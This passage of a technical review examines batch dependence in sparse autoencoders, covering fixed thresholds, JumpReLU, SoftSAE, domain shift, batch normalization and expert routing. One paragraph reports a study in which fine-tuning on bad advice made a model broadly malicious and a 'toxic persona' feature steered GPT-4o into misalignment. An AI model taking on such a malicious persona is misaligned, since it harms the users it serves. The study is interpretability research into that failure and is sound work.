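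Stevens's code has a fallback for an SAE whose threshold is still zero, for example because it was never trained. In evaluation mode, the fallback applies plain ReLU, which lets every positive pre-activation through. The program runs without an error, but the features are not sparse, and an SAE with 12,288 of them could have thousands active on each token. After the first training batch, θ is positive but still far too small, so the fallback no longer applies. Measuring L0 would reveal both problems.

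OpenMOSS presents the conversion as a recommended step, using the average of the minimum positive values.

### Rules that never compare inputs

Researchers can also avoid the problem by training with a rule that processes each input separately. TopK is the simplest such rule. It works the same way in training and at inference, so there is no threshold to estimate. However, it fixes L0 at k on every input, which is the limitation BatchTopK was designed to remove. Decode Research now lists TopK as a legacy design and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most uses.

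#### JumpReLU with learned thresholds

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) used JumpReLU for SAEs on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature, so it can adapt to features with different natural scales, whereas a converted BatchTopK SAE has to use one threshold for all of them.

The difficulty is in learning the thresholds. Moving a threshold from 1.50 to 1.51 changes nothing unless a pre-activation lies between the two, so the exact gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore relies on a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient when a pre-activation is close to the threshold. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the version that Anthropic's interpretability team uses. They write each threshold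 as e<sup>t</sup> and set

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{JumpReLU}(z,t)}{\partial t} = -\frac{e^{t}}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if } |z - e^{t}| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Only pre-activations inside a window of width ε can change the threshold through this gradient. McDougall and colleagues set ε to 0.001 and Conerly and colleagues set it to 2, but the two groups scale their inputs differently. After adjusting for scale, Conerly and colleagues' window is still about 40 times as wide for activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, the size in Gemma 2 2B.

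A wider window lets more pre-activations contribute to the gradient but makes the gradient cruder. This fits Decode Research's finding that the original method, from Google DeepMind, works well only with a lot of training data, ideally two billion tokens or more, and its advice to widen the window if L0 does not fall. Decode Research describes Anthropic's method as a bit easier to train but with more settings to choose. Anthropic's method also adds a small penalty on inactive features that fall below their thresholds, which Conerly and colleagues found very helpful against dead features.

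BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small in the 2024 comparison, but given the advice about training data, the JumpReLU SAEs may have needed longer training. All the SAEs in that comparison trained on one billion tokens, and the JumpReLU ones used the original method. McDougall and colleagues, who trained at much larger scale, consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at balancing sparsity against error.

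The original JumpReLU loss adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, and the researcher has to find the λ that gives the desired L0, which takes careful tuning according to *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026). The settings that Bussmann and colleagues used to match their three values of k show how much the answer varies:

| Target L0 | λ on GPT-2 Small | λ on Gemma 2 2B |
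|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

The Gemma value is five times the GPT-2 value at the lowest L0 and 1.25 times at the highest, so no single factor converts one model's settings to the other's.

McDougall and colleagues reduce this problem with a penalty that is smallest at a chosen target L*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

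Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features on x. As written, the penalty applies to each input separately, so it discourages variation in L0 between inputs. With a target of 32, a token with 16 active features and another with 48 average 32, but each incurs a penalty of 16λ. L0 can still vary where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

They also add a penalty on features that are active on too large a share of the batch. This penalty makes the gradient from each input depend on the other inputs in the batch, but the activation rule does not use those other inputs.

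#### Predicting the number of features

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, keep the TopK rule but let k depend on the input. A small network reads the activation vector and predicts a number between zero and a maximum, k<sub>max</sub>:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max} \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\text{MLP}(x))$$

At inference, SoftSAE rounds the predicted count and keeps that many of the input's largest pre-activations. Suppose k<sub>max</sub> is 4 and the network outputs 0.65 for token A and 0.5 for token C. The predicted counts are 2.6 and 2.0, which round to 3 and 2, so A keeps 5.0, 3.0 and 1.2, while C keeps 6.0 and 4.5. No shared threshold could make these selections, because it would have to keep A's 1.2 and reject C's 2.5.

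Ordinary TopK selection gives the prediction network no gradient, since the number of features changes in whole steps. In training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each pre-activation by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂. The SAE can learn to store information in features with tiny weights, which exact TopK would remove. To prevent that, Stępień and colleagues freeze the prediction network near the end of training and switch to exact TopK for the remaining steps. A penalty also discourages the average k̂ from exceeding a chosen budget.

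SoftSAE is partly a response to global thresholds. It argues that under a threshold, the number of active features varies for reasons that are "largely incidental", because several large values may reflect redundant features or noise instead of several distinct concepts. The objection is reasonable and also applies to batch selection, but SoftSAE only partly addresses it. Its prediction network sets how many features to keep, but the method still selects those with the largest values, so redundant features with large values would be kept first.

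The prediction network also adds many weights. Its hidden layer is as wide as the SAE, so for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features it adds about 38 million, roughly as many as the encoder has.

| Rule at inference | Control of L0 | Variation between inputs | Ease of training | Structural batch dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK with batch selection | Exact average in every batch | Yes, within each batch | Easy | Yes |
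| BatchTopK with fixed threshold | Set by k, approximate at inference | Yes | Easy, but θ needs checking | No |
| TopK | Exact on every input | None | Easy | No |
| JumpReLU with learned thresholds | Indirect, through a penalty | Yes | Harder, with more tuning and often more data | No |
| SoftSAE | Budget on the average | Yes, through a predicted k | Extra network and a separate final phase | No |

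For an existing BatchTopK SAE, the fixed threshold is the only one of the four batch-independent options that requires no further training. JumpReLU and SoftSAE each need learned parameters that the SAE lacks, and substituting TopK worked poorly when the developers tried it in 2024.

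## What a fixed threshold does when the data shift

A fixed threshold lets the average number of active features change with the data, whereas batch selection keeps that average constant by changing the cutoff. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* calls the thresholded form "equivalent" to BatchTopK selection. This is nearly true for large shuffled batches of training text, because their cutoffs hardly vary, but it isn't true for other text. In the earlier example with k = 32, batch selection gives both dense and sparse texts an average of 32 features per token, while a fixed threshold gives dense text 48 and sparse text 16.

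Calibration sets the average L0 to k for the training mixture, and nothing holds it at k anywhere else.

A change in L0 is not necessarily an error. If the dense text does contain more features, an L0 of 48 is more accurate than 32. Huang and colleagues point out that under a fixed budget, a feature can drop out because other features outrank it, even though the evidence for it is still there. Under a fixed threshold, it drops out only if its own pre-activation falls.

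But L0 can also change for reasons unrelated to content. Suppose activation vectors are 20% longer on some new kind of text and the SAE's biases are zero. Every pre-activation is then scaled up by 20%, which has the same effect on L0 as lowering the threshold from 2.1 to 1.75. If the number of features above a threshold halves each time the threshold rises by 1, L0 goes from 32 to about 41. Batch selection would handle this case better, because rescaling a whole batch leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues removed such differences by subtracting each activation vector's mean and scaling the result to length one before encoding it. That correction uses only the input, so it doesn't reintroduce batch dependence.

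When an SAE has no feature for an unfamiliar concept, it might represent the concept with several loosely related features, which raises L0, or with none that reach the threshold, which lowers L0. L0 alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases from a real difference in density.

### Measurements on new domains

There are few direct measurements of L0 for a BatchTopK SAE on new domains. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained one with k = 50 on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, using educational web text. They converted it to JumpReLU with a threshold set on the training data, then ran it on chemistry texts, UN debates and text in seven other languages. For each domain, they also trained a small second SAE, with 1,024 features and k = 5, to reconstruct the first one's reconstruction error. The table gives L0 and the explained variance,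 which is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

| Text | L0, original SAE | Explained variance | L0 with added features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 50 | 71.9% | 50–51 | 71.7–71.9% |
| UN debates | 56 | 69.3% | 61 | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 47 | 57.1% | 52 | 71.6% |
| Dutch | 48 | 56.8% | 53 | 74.4% |
| German | 52 | 55.9% | 57 | 73.3% |
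| Italian | 53 | 54.3% | 58 | 74.2% |
| Portuguese | 54 | 53.2% | 59 | 73.5% |
| Polish | 52 | 51.0% | 57 | 74.8% |
| Russian | 57 | 45.5% | 62 | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 58 | 34.8% | 63 | 69.5% |

The drift in L0 is fairly small, from 6% below the target to 16% above it. This is much less than the drift for the dense and sparse texts in the example, although averages over a whole domain can hide larger differences between documents. Based on these figures, batch selection on large batches from each domain would have removed about eight active features per token from the Japanese text and added about three to the chemistry text.

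Reconstruction worsens far more than L0 changes. L0 is twice as far from 50 on UN debates as on chemistry, yet the SAE explains more of the variance on UN debates (69%) than on chemistry (57%). On Japanese, the SAE uses more features than usual but explains less than half as much variance as on general text.

These measurements don't test the threshold separately, since the SAE's directions may also fit the new text badly. The results of adding features suggest that the directions are the main problem. On Russian, the original SAE already had seven more active features than on general text, yet adding five from a second SAE trained on Russian raised explained variance by 27 percentage points. On UN debates, Koriagin and colleagues also varied k for the second SAE. Raising k from 5 to 50 increased total L0 from 61 to 106 but explained variance only from 77.4% to 79.8%. So adjusting the threshold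 to bring L0 back to 50 would probably do little for any of these domains, and on most of them it would remove features.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, reached a similar conclusion with JumpReLU. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs of *Gemma Scope*. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance at similar L0 across the range of L0 values, so the number of active features can't account for the advantage. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because each SAE learned its thresholds along with its directions.

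The size of the advantage is less certain. The medical collection has about 50 million tokens and training used 49 million, which leaves little for a separate test unless training repeated some of the text. O'Neill and colleagues also put every example into a uniform format. A specialized SAE can exploit that regularity, which other medical writing may not have.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful features either. Dugan and colleagues built detectors of AI-written text from JumpReLU features. They used Gemma Scope's SAEs as released, the same SAEs fine-tuned on the detection texts, and SAEs fine-tuned for a copy of Gemma 2 2B that they had trained as a detector. At layer 22, the SAE fine-tuned on the ordinary model had an average L0 of 74 and left 13.8% of the variance unexplained. The one for the detector model had an average L0 of only 7 and left 5.2% unexplained.

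On texts like the training data, the detector model's features gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.5, and the ordinary model's gave 92.6. On a separate test set, the detector model's features scored 76.1 and the ordinary model's scored 92.2. The detector model scored only 75.2 on that test set without an SAE, so its SAE seems to have faithfully reproduced a model that generalizes poorly. The two SAEs' errors are not directly comparable, because the SAEs reconstruct activations from different models.

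The comparison between the released and fine-tuned SAEs on the ordinary model is more relevant to a shift in the data. Fine-tuning raised F1 on the same test set from 88.9 to 92.2 but lowered it slightly on another collection, RAID, from 92.3 to 91.8. Because fine-tuning changed directions and thresholds together, even the gain is weak evidence about the threshold's effect.

### From pretraining text to chat

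Researchers often train an SAE on the kind of text used for pretraining and then apply it to a chat model. This can change both the text and the model that produces the activations.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) changed only the model. It ran Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, made for the original Gemma 2 2B, on both that model and its chat version, using 409,000 tokens of the same web text for each. Replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 on the original model and 0.886 on the chat model. The increase was less than 3% larger on the chat model, but the test contained no conversations.

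Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, changed both the model and the data. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model and pretraining text, then applied it to chats with later versions of the model. They were studying why fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model malicious in general. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after such fine-tuning, then narrowed these to ten by testing the effect of adding each feature's direction to the model's activations. Adding one of the ten, which they call "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

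Some directions learned from pretraining text are therefore useful in chat. The result doesn't show that a fixed threshold transfers, because TopK with k = 64 keeps L0 constant, and adding a direction to the activations bypasses the activation rule. It also covers only ten features selected from 2.1 million, so we can't infer from it how well a typical feature transfers.

Other features appear to be missing altogether, and no threshold can activate a feature that the SAE never learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on pretraining text failed to capture refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data succeeded.

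### The wrong L0 in training and afterwards

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present evidence that training with L0 too high or too low produces wrong features. Their result does not show that features become wrong when a shift in the data changes L0 after training.

Their smallest experiment used artificial data with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. They started a BatchTopK SAE from the five correct directions and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. It moved away from the correct solution, and the directions for the other four features each absorbed part of the first. When they instead made the first feature tend to be absent where the others were present, the four directions absorbed a negative part of it. They suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative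 component of a Harry Potter feature.

A short calculation shows why training rewards this. Suppose feature 1 is present with value 1, feature 0 accompanies it half the time, also with value 1, and there is no slot left for feature 0. If the two true directions are perpendicular and the SAE uses the direction d₁ + a·d₀ for feature 1, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

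The correct direction, with a = 0, has an error of 0.5. Mixing in half of feature 0 reduces it to 0.25.

Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but it affected fewer directions. On the larger artificial data set described earlier, where the true L0 was 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct directions, while mixing affected every direction in the SAE trained with an L0 of 5.

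The weights no longer change after training, so a threshold that fits new text badly causes errors only in the list of active features, and a better threshold can correct them. If the threshold lets through too few features, the output is incomplete, but the remaining features keep their directions and values. If it lets through too many, the output includes extra weak activations, some of which may come from overlap between directions rather than from anything in the text.

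Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand with correct feature directions. When its L0 was below the true L0, it reconstructed the data worse than trained SAEs that blended features. Explained variance can therefore drop after a threshold change even when the features are good.

A new threshold also cannot repair directions that training got wrong. In BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that classifiers that each used a few features worked best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Lowering the threshold of an SAE trained with k = 50 until 200 features are active would not make it equivalent to one trained with k = 200.

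### A few extreme tokens

Averages of L0 and error can be misleading if a few tokens have very large activation vectors. Language models produce these "massive activations" on a small share of tokens, often the first in a text, and the large values lie mostly along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

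Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The total unexplained fraction is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

FVU₁ is the fraction of variance unexplained along the dominant direction, and FVU<sub>rest</sub> is the fraction unexplained everywhere else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second has a tiny weight. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If a change of domain raised the 33% to 50%, the total variance explained would fall only to about 99.94%.

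BatchTopK has the same problem. On DINOv2-base, a vision model, BatchTopK SAEs failed to explain only 1.3% of the total variance but 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

This also affects comparisons between studies. Koriagin and colleagues report 71.9% explained variance for a Qwen model, while Delisle and Tan report 99.96% for the same model. The SAEs differ in several ways, but the choice of layer and the treatment of extreme tokens could easily explain more of the gap than the quality of the SAEs.

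For Qwen Scope, a published collection of SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total when Delisle and Tan included every token. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

Extreme tokens could distort L0 too. Suppose the first token of every text activates 2,000 features, and a researcher calibrates the threshold to an average L0 of 32 on texts of 128 tokens. The first token contributes 15.6 to that average, so the other tokens have only about 16.5 active features each. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the average would fall to about 17.5 even if the other tokens behaved as before. Extreme tokens can also lower the average, as in the GPT-2 experiments of 2024, where start tokens had very few active features. Reporting the median L0, or leaving out the extreme tokens, would avoid both errors.

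### Recalibrating and retraining

The easiest response to a shift is to measure it. A researcher who applies an SAE to a new domain can report L0 there and on the training text, along with the reconstruction error outside any dominant direction. The Japanese result shows why both measurements are needed, since the SAE fits badly there even though L0 is only 58 instead of 50.

If the features fit reasonably well but L0 is off, the researcher can recalibrate the threshold on a representative sample and then freeze it. *Llama Scope* (2024) sets its threshold once, so that TopK-trained SAEs average K active features across the training distribution. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a TopK SAE on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then fine-tuned it on 7.7 billion tokens of chat to bring it closer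 to its intended use. They then gave all its features one shared threshold that left an average of 64 active per token. They used a threshold partly because it let them compute each feature independently of the others.

Freezing a new threshold for each domain keeps the SAE batch invariant but complicates comparisons between domains. If a researcher calibrates one threshold on medical papers and another on weather reports, both collections will have an average L0 of k by construction, just as under batch selection. To compare how many features the two collections activate, the researcher needs to use the same threshold for both.

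Of these remedies, only training on the target data can add missing features. Its drawbacks depend on how much of the SAE changes. When Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their whole SAE on chemistry, explained variance there rose from 57.1% to 83.7%, compared with 71.6% when they added a small second SAE instead. But on general text, the fine-tuned SAE's L0 rose to 95 and its explained variance fell from 71.9% to 44.8%. Fine-tuning on UN debates or Russian had similar effects, with L0 on general text reaching 81 and 66 respectively. These drifts are much larger than any the original SAE showed on new domains. A high L0 can therefore accompany a poor reconstruction.

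The second SAE avoids most of this damage because it leaves the original features and their threshold unchanged, so existing explanations of those features remain valid. But it needs plenty of data. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens per domain and found that with fewer than 100 million, adding the second SAE could cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%. With either kind of training, L0 may also need to be chosen again. If a domain is denser than the original mixture, fine-tuning with the old k could push the SAE towards the blended directions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe.

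Recalibrating the threshold on each incoming batch would keep L0 on target, but an input's active features would again depend on the rest of its batch. The threshold that leaves exactly n × k values in a batch of n inputs is the batch cutoff, so this procedure is the same as BatchTopK selection.

Smoothing the updates makes each change smaller but spreads it over time. Suppose a server moves its threshold 1% of the way towards each new batch's cutoff. Raising one batch's cutoff by one unit then raises the threshold by 0.01, and half of that increase remains 69 batches later. An input's features therefore depend on earlier requests as well as on those in its own batch, so an investigator would need the server's history or a record of the threshold at that moment to reproduce them.

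Calibrating the threshold on each document has a similar flaw, because later tokens would affect the features of earlier ones. A system can safely use different thresholds for languages such as Russian and English if it chooses between them using only information about the input that was available when the model processed it. If the traffic changes over months, engineers can recalibrate on a stored sample, give the new threshold a version number and record that number with every output.

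## Batch normalization and expert routing

Batch normalization and expert-choice routing, two widely used network layers, also let the inputs in a training batch affect one another. Researchers have measured the effect of replacing the batch with a stored constant at inference in both layers, as BatchTopK does with a fixed threshold. Because these layers are part of the model itself, the replacement affects the model's accuracy.

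### Batch normalization in training and at inference

Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network on a common scale. For each node in a layer, it takes the values x₁ to x<sub>m</sub> on the m inputs of a training batch, subtracts their mean μ<sub>B</sub> and divides by their standard deviation σ<sub>B</sub>. Two learned constants, γ and β, then rescale and shift the result:

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta$$

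Suppose γ is 1, β is 0 and a node has the value 5 on some image. The output is 2 if the batch has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but 0.5 if it has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. This structural dependence is stronger than in BatchTopK, where the other inputs can switch a feature off but can't change the value of one that stays on.

At inference, running averages μ and σ from training replace the batch's own statistics:

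$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

If μ and σ are both 2, the image's output is 1.5 in every batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy included this switch in 2015 because they wanted a trained network's output to depend only on its input. *Batch Renormalization* (Ioffe, 2017) described a drawback. In training, the later layers learn from values normalized with the batch's statistics, but at inference they receive values normalized with the running averages. This difference is small for large batches of unrelated images and can even help the network generalize, but it can seriously hurt performance when the batches are small or the images are related.

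Using the running averages in training too would remove the mismatch, but it makes training fail. A training step may increase a bias to reduce the loss even though normalization will later cancel the change. The weights can then grow without limit while the loss stays the same.

Batch renormalization instead corrects each value after normalizing it with the batch:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}\,r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \quad d = \frac{\mu_B - \mu}{\sigma}$$

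The batch's mean and standard deviation cancel, which leaves (x<sub>i</sub> − μ)/σ, the same value as at inference. In the first batch of the example, r and d are both 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The gradient calculation treats r and d as constants but still passes through μ<sub>B</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub>, which keeps training stable. Ioffe also limited r and d, starting with ordinary batch normalization and loosening the limits as training went on.

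He tested both methods on Inception v3, an image classifier, using the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The table shows accuracy on new images. All results use running averages at inference.

| Images normalized together in training | Batch normalization | Batch renormalization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random images | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| 4 random images | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| 16 pairs, each from one class | 67% | 78.5% |

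In the last row, ordinary batch normalization let the network exploit the pairing of every image with another from the same class. Accuracy rose to 76.5% when the test batches also contained pairs and the network normalized with those batches' statistics. It rose to 77.4% when Ioffe instead split each pair between the two halves of the training batch and normalized each half separately.

Renormalization did not fully repair training with groups of four. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to two more batch averages, used in computing the gradients, which renormalization leaves as noisy as before.

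### When batch statistics do better

A network is sometimes less accurate with stored statistics than with statistics computed from the test input. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, added batch normalization to the part of an object detector that classifies hundreds of candidate regions in an image. In training, each processor normalized the regions of a single image together. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 30.7 with stored statistics and 41.5 with the statistics of the test image's own regions.

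The cause was probably the same as with Ioffe's pairs. Regions of one image carry information about each other, and the network had learned to use it. When Wu and Johnson shuffled regions between processors during training, so that each batch mixed regions from several images, the detector scored 41.7 with stored statistics. Batch statistics had therefore helped because the regions in each training batch were correlated. BatchTopK SAEs normally train on shuffled activations, which matches the setup where stored statistics did well.

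Small training batches have a similar effect. Wu and Johnson trained ResNet-50, another image classifier, while normalizing only two images at a time. Its error was 35.5% with running averages. Recomputing the statistics with the weights frozen reduced the error to 32.0%, so part of it came from poor estimates. Using batch statistics at test time reduced it by about another 6.5 percentage points, because the weights had adapted to very noisy normalization. With larger groups, stored statistics were slightly better than batch statistics, and the error was lowest with groups of 32 to 128.

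Wu and Johnson also measured how much a lagging running average can increase error, a risk that also applies to BatchTopK thresholds. In a run that used 8,192 images per training step, the error after 30 of 100 passes through the data was 52.8% with running averages and 39.4% with statistics recomputed from a thousand images. By the end of training, the difference had shrunk to about 0.2 percentage points.

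Wu and Johnson warn that using batch statistics at inference is "often not a legitimate algorithm", because the predictions are no longer independent. They consider the detector an exception because it processes one image at a time. The result for an image therefore depends only on that image, even though the results for its regions depend on one another. A similar argument for running BatchTopK on one text at a time is weaker, because later tokens would change the features of earlier ones.

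### Test-time adaptation and correlated streams

Batch statistics can also help when the data change after training. Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using unlabeled test inputs, and many methods begin by replacing the stored means and variances with those of the test batch. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a 2026 survey, gives 200 images as a common batch size on small-image benchmarks and calls reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic.

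The gains in accuracy can be large. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested TENT, a method that also adjusts some of the weights, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images artificially corrupted with effects such as noise and fog. Under the most severe corruptions, accuracy was 81.4% with TENT and 56.5% without adaptation. Under the mildest, it was 90.9% with TENT and 86.9% without.

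Some of this benefit is available without batch dependence. Wu and Johnson re-estimated a classifier's statistics from 1,000 corrupted images, froze them, and tested the classifier on other images with the same corruption. The error fell from 64.4% to 52.5% for random noise and from 40.8% to 33.1% for altered contrast. But using the contrast statistics on clean images raised the error from 23.4% to 39.7%. Re-estimating and freezing the statistics is equivalent to recalibrating an SAE's threshold on a new domain.

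*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the data, such as a change in the weather, from correlation over time, such as the same object appearing in consecutive video frames. Batch statistics can correct for a shift but work poorly when the data are correlated over time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Batch Size Can Be One* that if many examples of one class arrive in a row, even a large batch consists mostly of that class, so the batch's statistics reflect the class instead of the shift.

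Suppose a node that responds to fur averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else. In a varied batch with a mean of 3, the average dog is 5 above the mean. In a batch of dogs the mean is 8, so the average dog is at zero, and normalization removes the evidence that these are dogs. Hwang and colleagues' experiments feed the model one image at a time, so they don't measure this effect. But *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025), which tested existing methods on correlated and mixed streams, attributes their poor results mainly to the failure of batch normalization.

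Other kinds of correlation within a batch can help. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, trained image classifiers on one domain (a type of image) after another. After each domain, they adapted the classifiers to unlabeled images from the next and tested them on all the domains so far. When the classifiers used the statistics of each test batch, their average score over six benchmarks was 60.9 if each batch came from one domain and 53.9 if the batches mixed domains.

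One step in the ImageNet-C results shows why the source of the statistics matters. The classifier had trained on images with several kinds of noise and then adapted to out-of-focus images. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy.

| Source of the statistics | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on out-of-focus images |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 42.5% | 0.1% |
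| Adaptation to out-of-focus images | 0.1% | 28.5% |
| Each mixed test batch | 23.5% | 20.3% |
| Separate statistics for each domain | 42.6% | 28.6% |

The first two rows both use stored constants, and each works on one domain and fails completely on the other. These failures are far worse than anything in the BatchTopK measurements on new domains, although the shift between domains is extreme here and the adaptation changed some weights as well as the statistics. A mixed batch gives a compromise that suits neither domain well.

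The last row is Li Combeau and colleagues' own method, DOSE. It stores statistics for each domain and infers an image's domain from the means and variances of that image's own pixels and early features, so no prediction depends on the rest of the batch. When training also replayed 200 stored images from earlier domains, DOSE scored 61.6 on average, slightly more than the 60.7 for ordinary adaptation with batches from one domain. Without the replay it scored 55.8, well below the corresponding 60.9. DOSE also needs domains it can tell apart. It identified the domain of 97% of images in one benchmark but only 27% in another, where guessing would give 25%.

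Normalizing with a batch's statistics removes whatever its members have in common. This helps if the images are all foggy, but hurts if they all belong to the class the network is supposed to recognize. A batch cutoff in an SAE can likewise help or hurt, because it removes both irrelevant differences in scale and real differences in the density of active features.

Layer normalization and group normalization also avoid the problem, because they compute their statistics from each input separately. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that models using either method were more stable under test-time adaptation than models with batch normalization. Language models usually use layer normalization or a similar method, so batch normalization rarely causes batch dependence in the activations passed to their SAEs.

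### Token choice and expert choice

Language models can acquire structural batch dependence through their experts instead. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router gives token t a score r<sub>t,i</sub> for each expert i, and only some of the experts process the token. The layer's output is

$$y_t = \sum_i z_{t,i}\,p_{t,i}\,E_i(x_t)$$

where E<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) is the output of expert i, p<sub>t,i</sub> is a weight computed from the score, and z<sub>t,i</sub> is 1 if the token goes to that expert and 0 otherwise.

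Under token choice, the usual rule, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so designers add a penalty or adjust the scores during training to even out the load. Some systems also cap the number of tokens an expert accepts. The experts that process a token can then depend on which other sequences the server is handling, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*.

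Expert choice reverses the selection, so each expert receives the k tokens with the highest scores for it from a pool of N tokens. Every expert gets the same number of tokens, but the number of experts per token can vary. In SAE terms, token choice corresponds to TopK, and expert choice corresponds to Ayonrinde's Feature Choice, which limits the number of tokens per feature. BatchTopK differs from both because it selects the largest activations across all features and tokens together.

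Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a text of four, and the scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. It takes the first and third. If the fourth token had scored 0.8, the expert would have taken it instead of the third. The third token's routing therefore depends on the fourth, which doesn't exist yet when a model that writes one token at a time processes the third. This dependence is also a problem in training, because the model is supposed to predict the fourth token from the first three, but the third token's routing already contains some information about the fourth.

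One partial solution is for each expert to select among the current tokens of different sequences, which are all available at the same time. Selection then no longer depends on later tokens in the same text, but a user's output depends on other users' requests, which raises privacy concerns.

### Expert Threshold routing

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, replace the competition with a separate threshold c<sub>i</sub> for each expert. A token goes to every expert whose threshold its score exceeds:

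$$z_{t,i} = 1 \ \text{ if } r_{t,i} > c_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

After each training batch, the threshold moves slightly towards the score that would have been the cutoff under expert choice:

$$c_i \leftarrow \beta\,c_i + (1-\beta)\,r_i^{(k)}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> is the k-th largest score for expert i in the batch. With β = 0.999, the threshold reflects roughly the last thousand batches. A batch affects the threshold only after its own tokens have gone to their experts, and at inference the threshold stays fixed.

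An average this slow is badly wrong at the start, when the scores change quickly and few tokens exceed the thresholds. Sun and colleagues therefore use expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, while the averages settle. They call this warm-up crucial, but the final evaluation loss was 2.844 both with and without it. The model trained without it scored lower on a set of benchmark tasks (16.9 versus 19.9), but those scores also differed by several points in other comparisons where the loss barely changed.

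The main comparison used models with 575 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each token went to one shared expert and, on average, one of 16 others. The size of the expert-choice pool varied in training, but all of these models were evaluated with stored thresholds, the same conversion that BatchTopK SAEs undergo. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

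| Routing in training | Pool in tokens | Training loss | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |
| Expert Threshold | none | not listed | 2.844 |
| Token choice with a balancing penalty | none | not listed | 2.892 |

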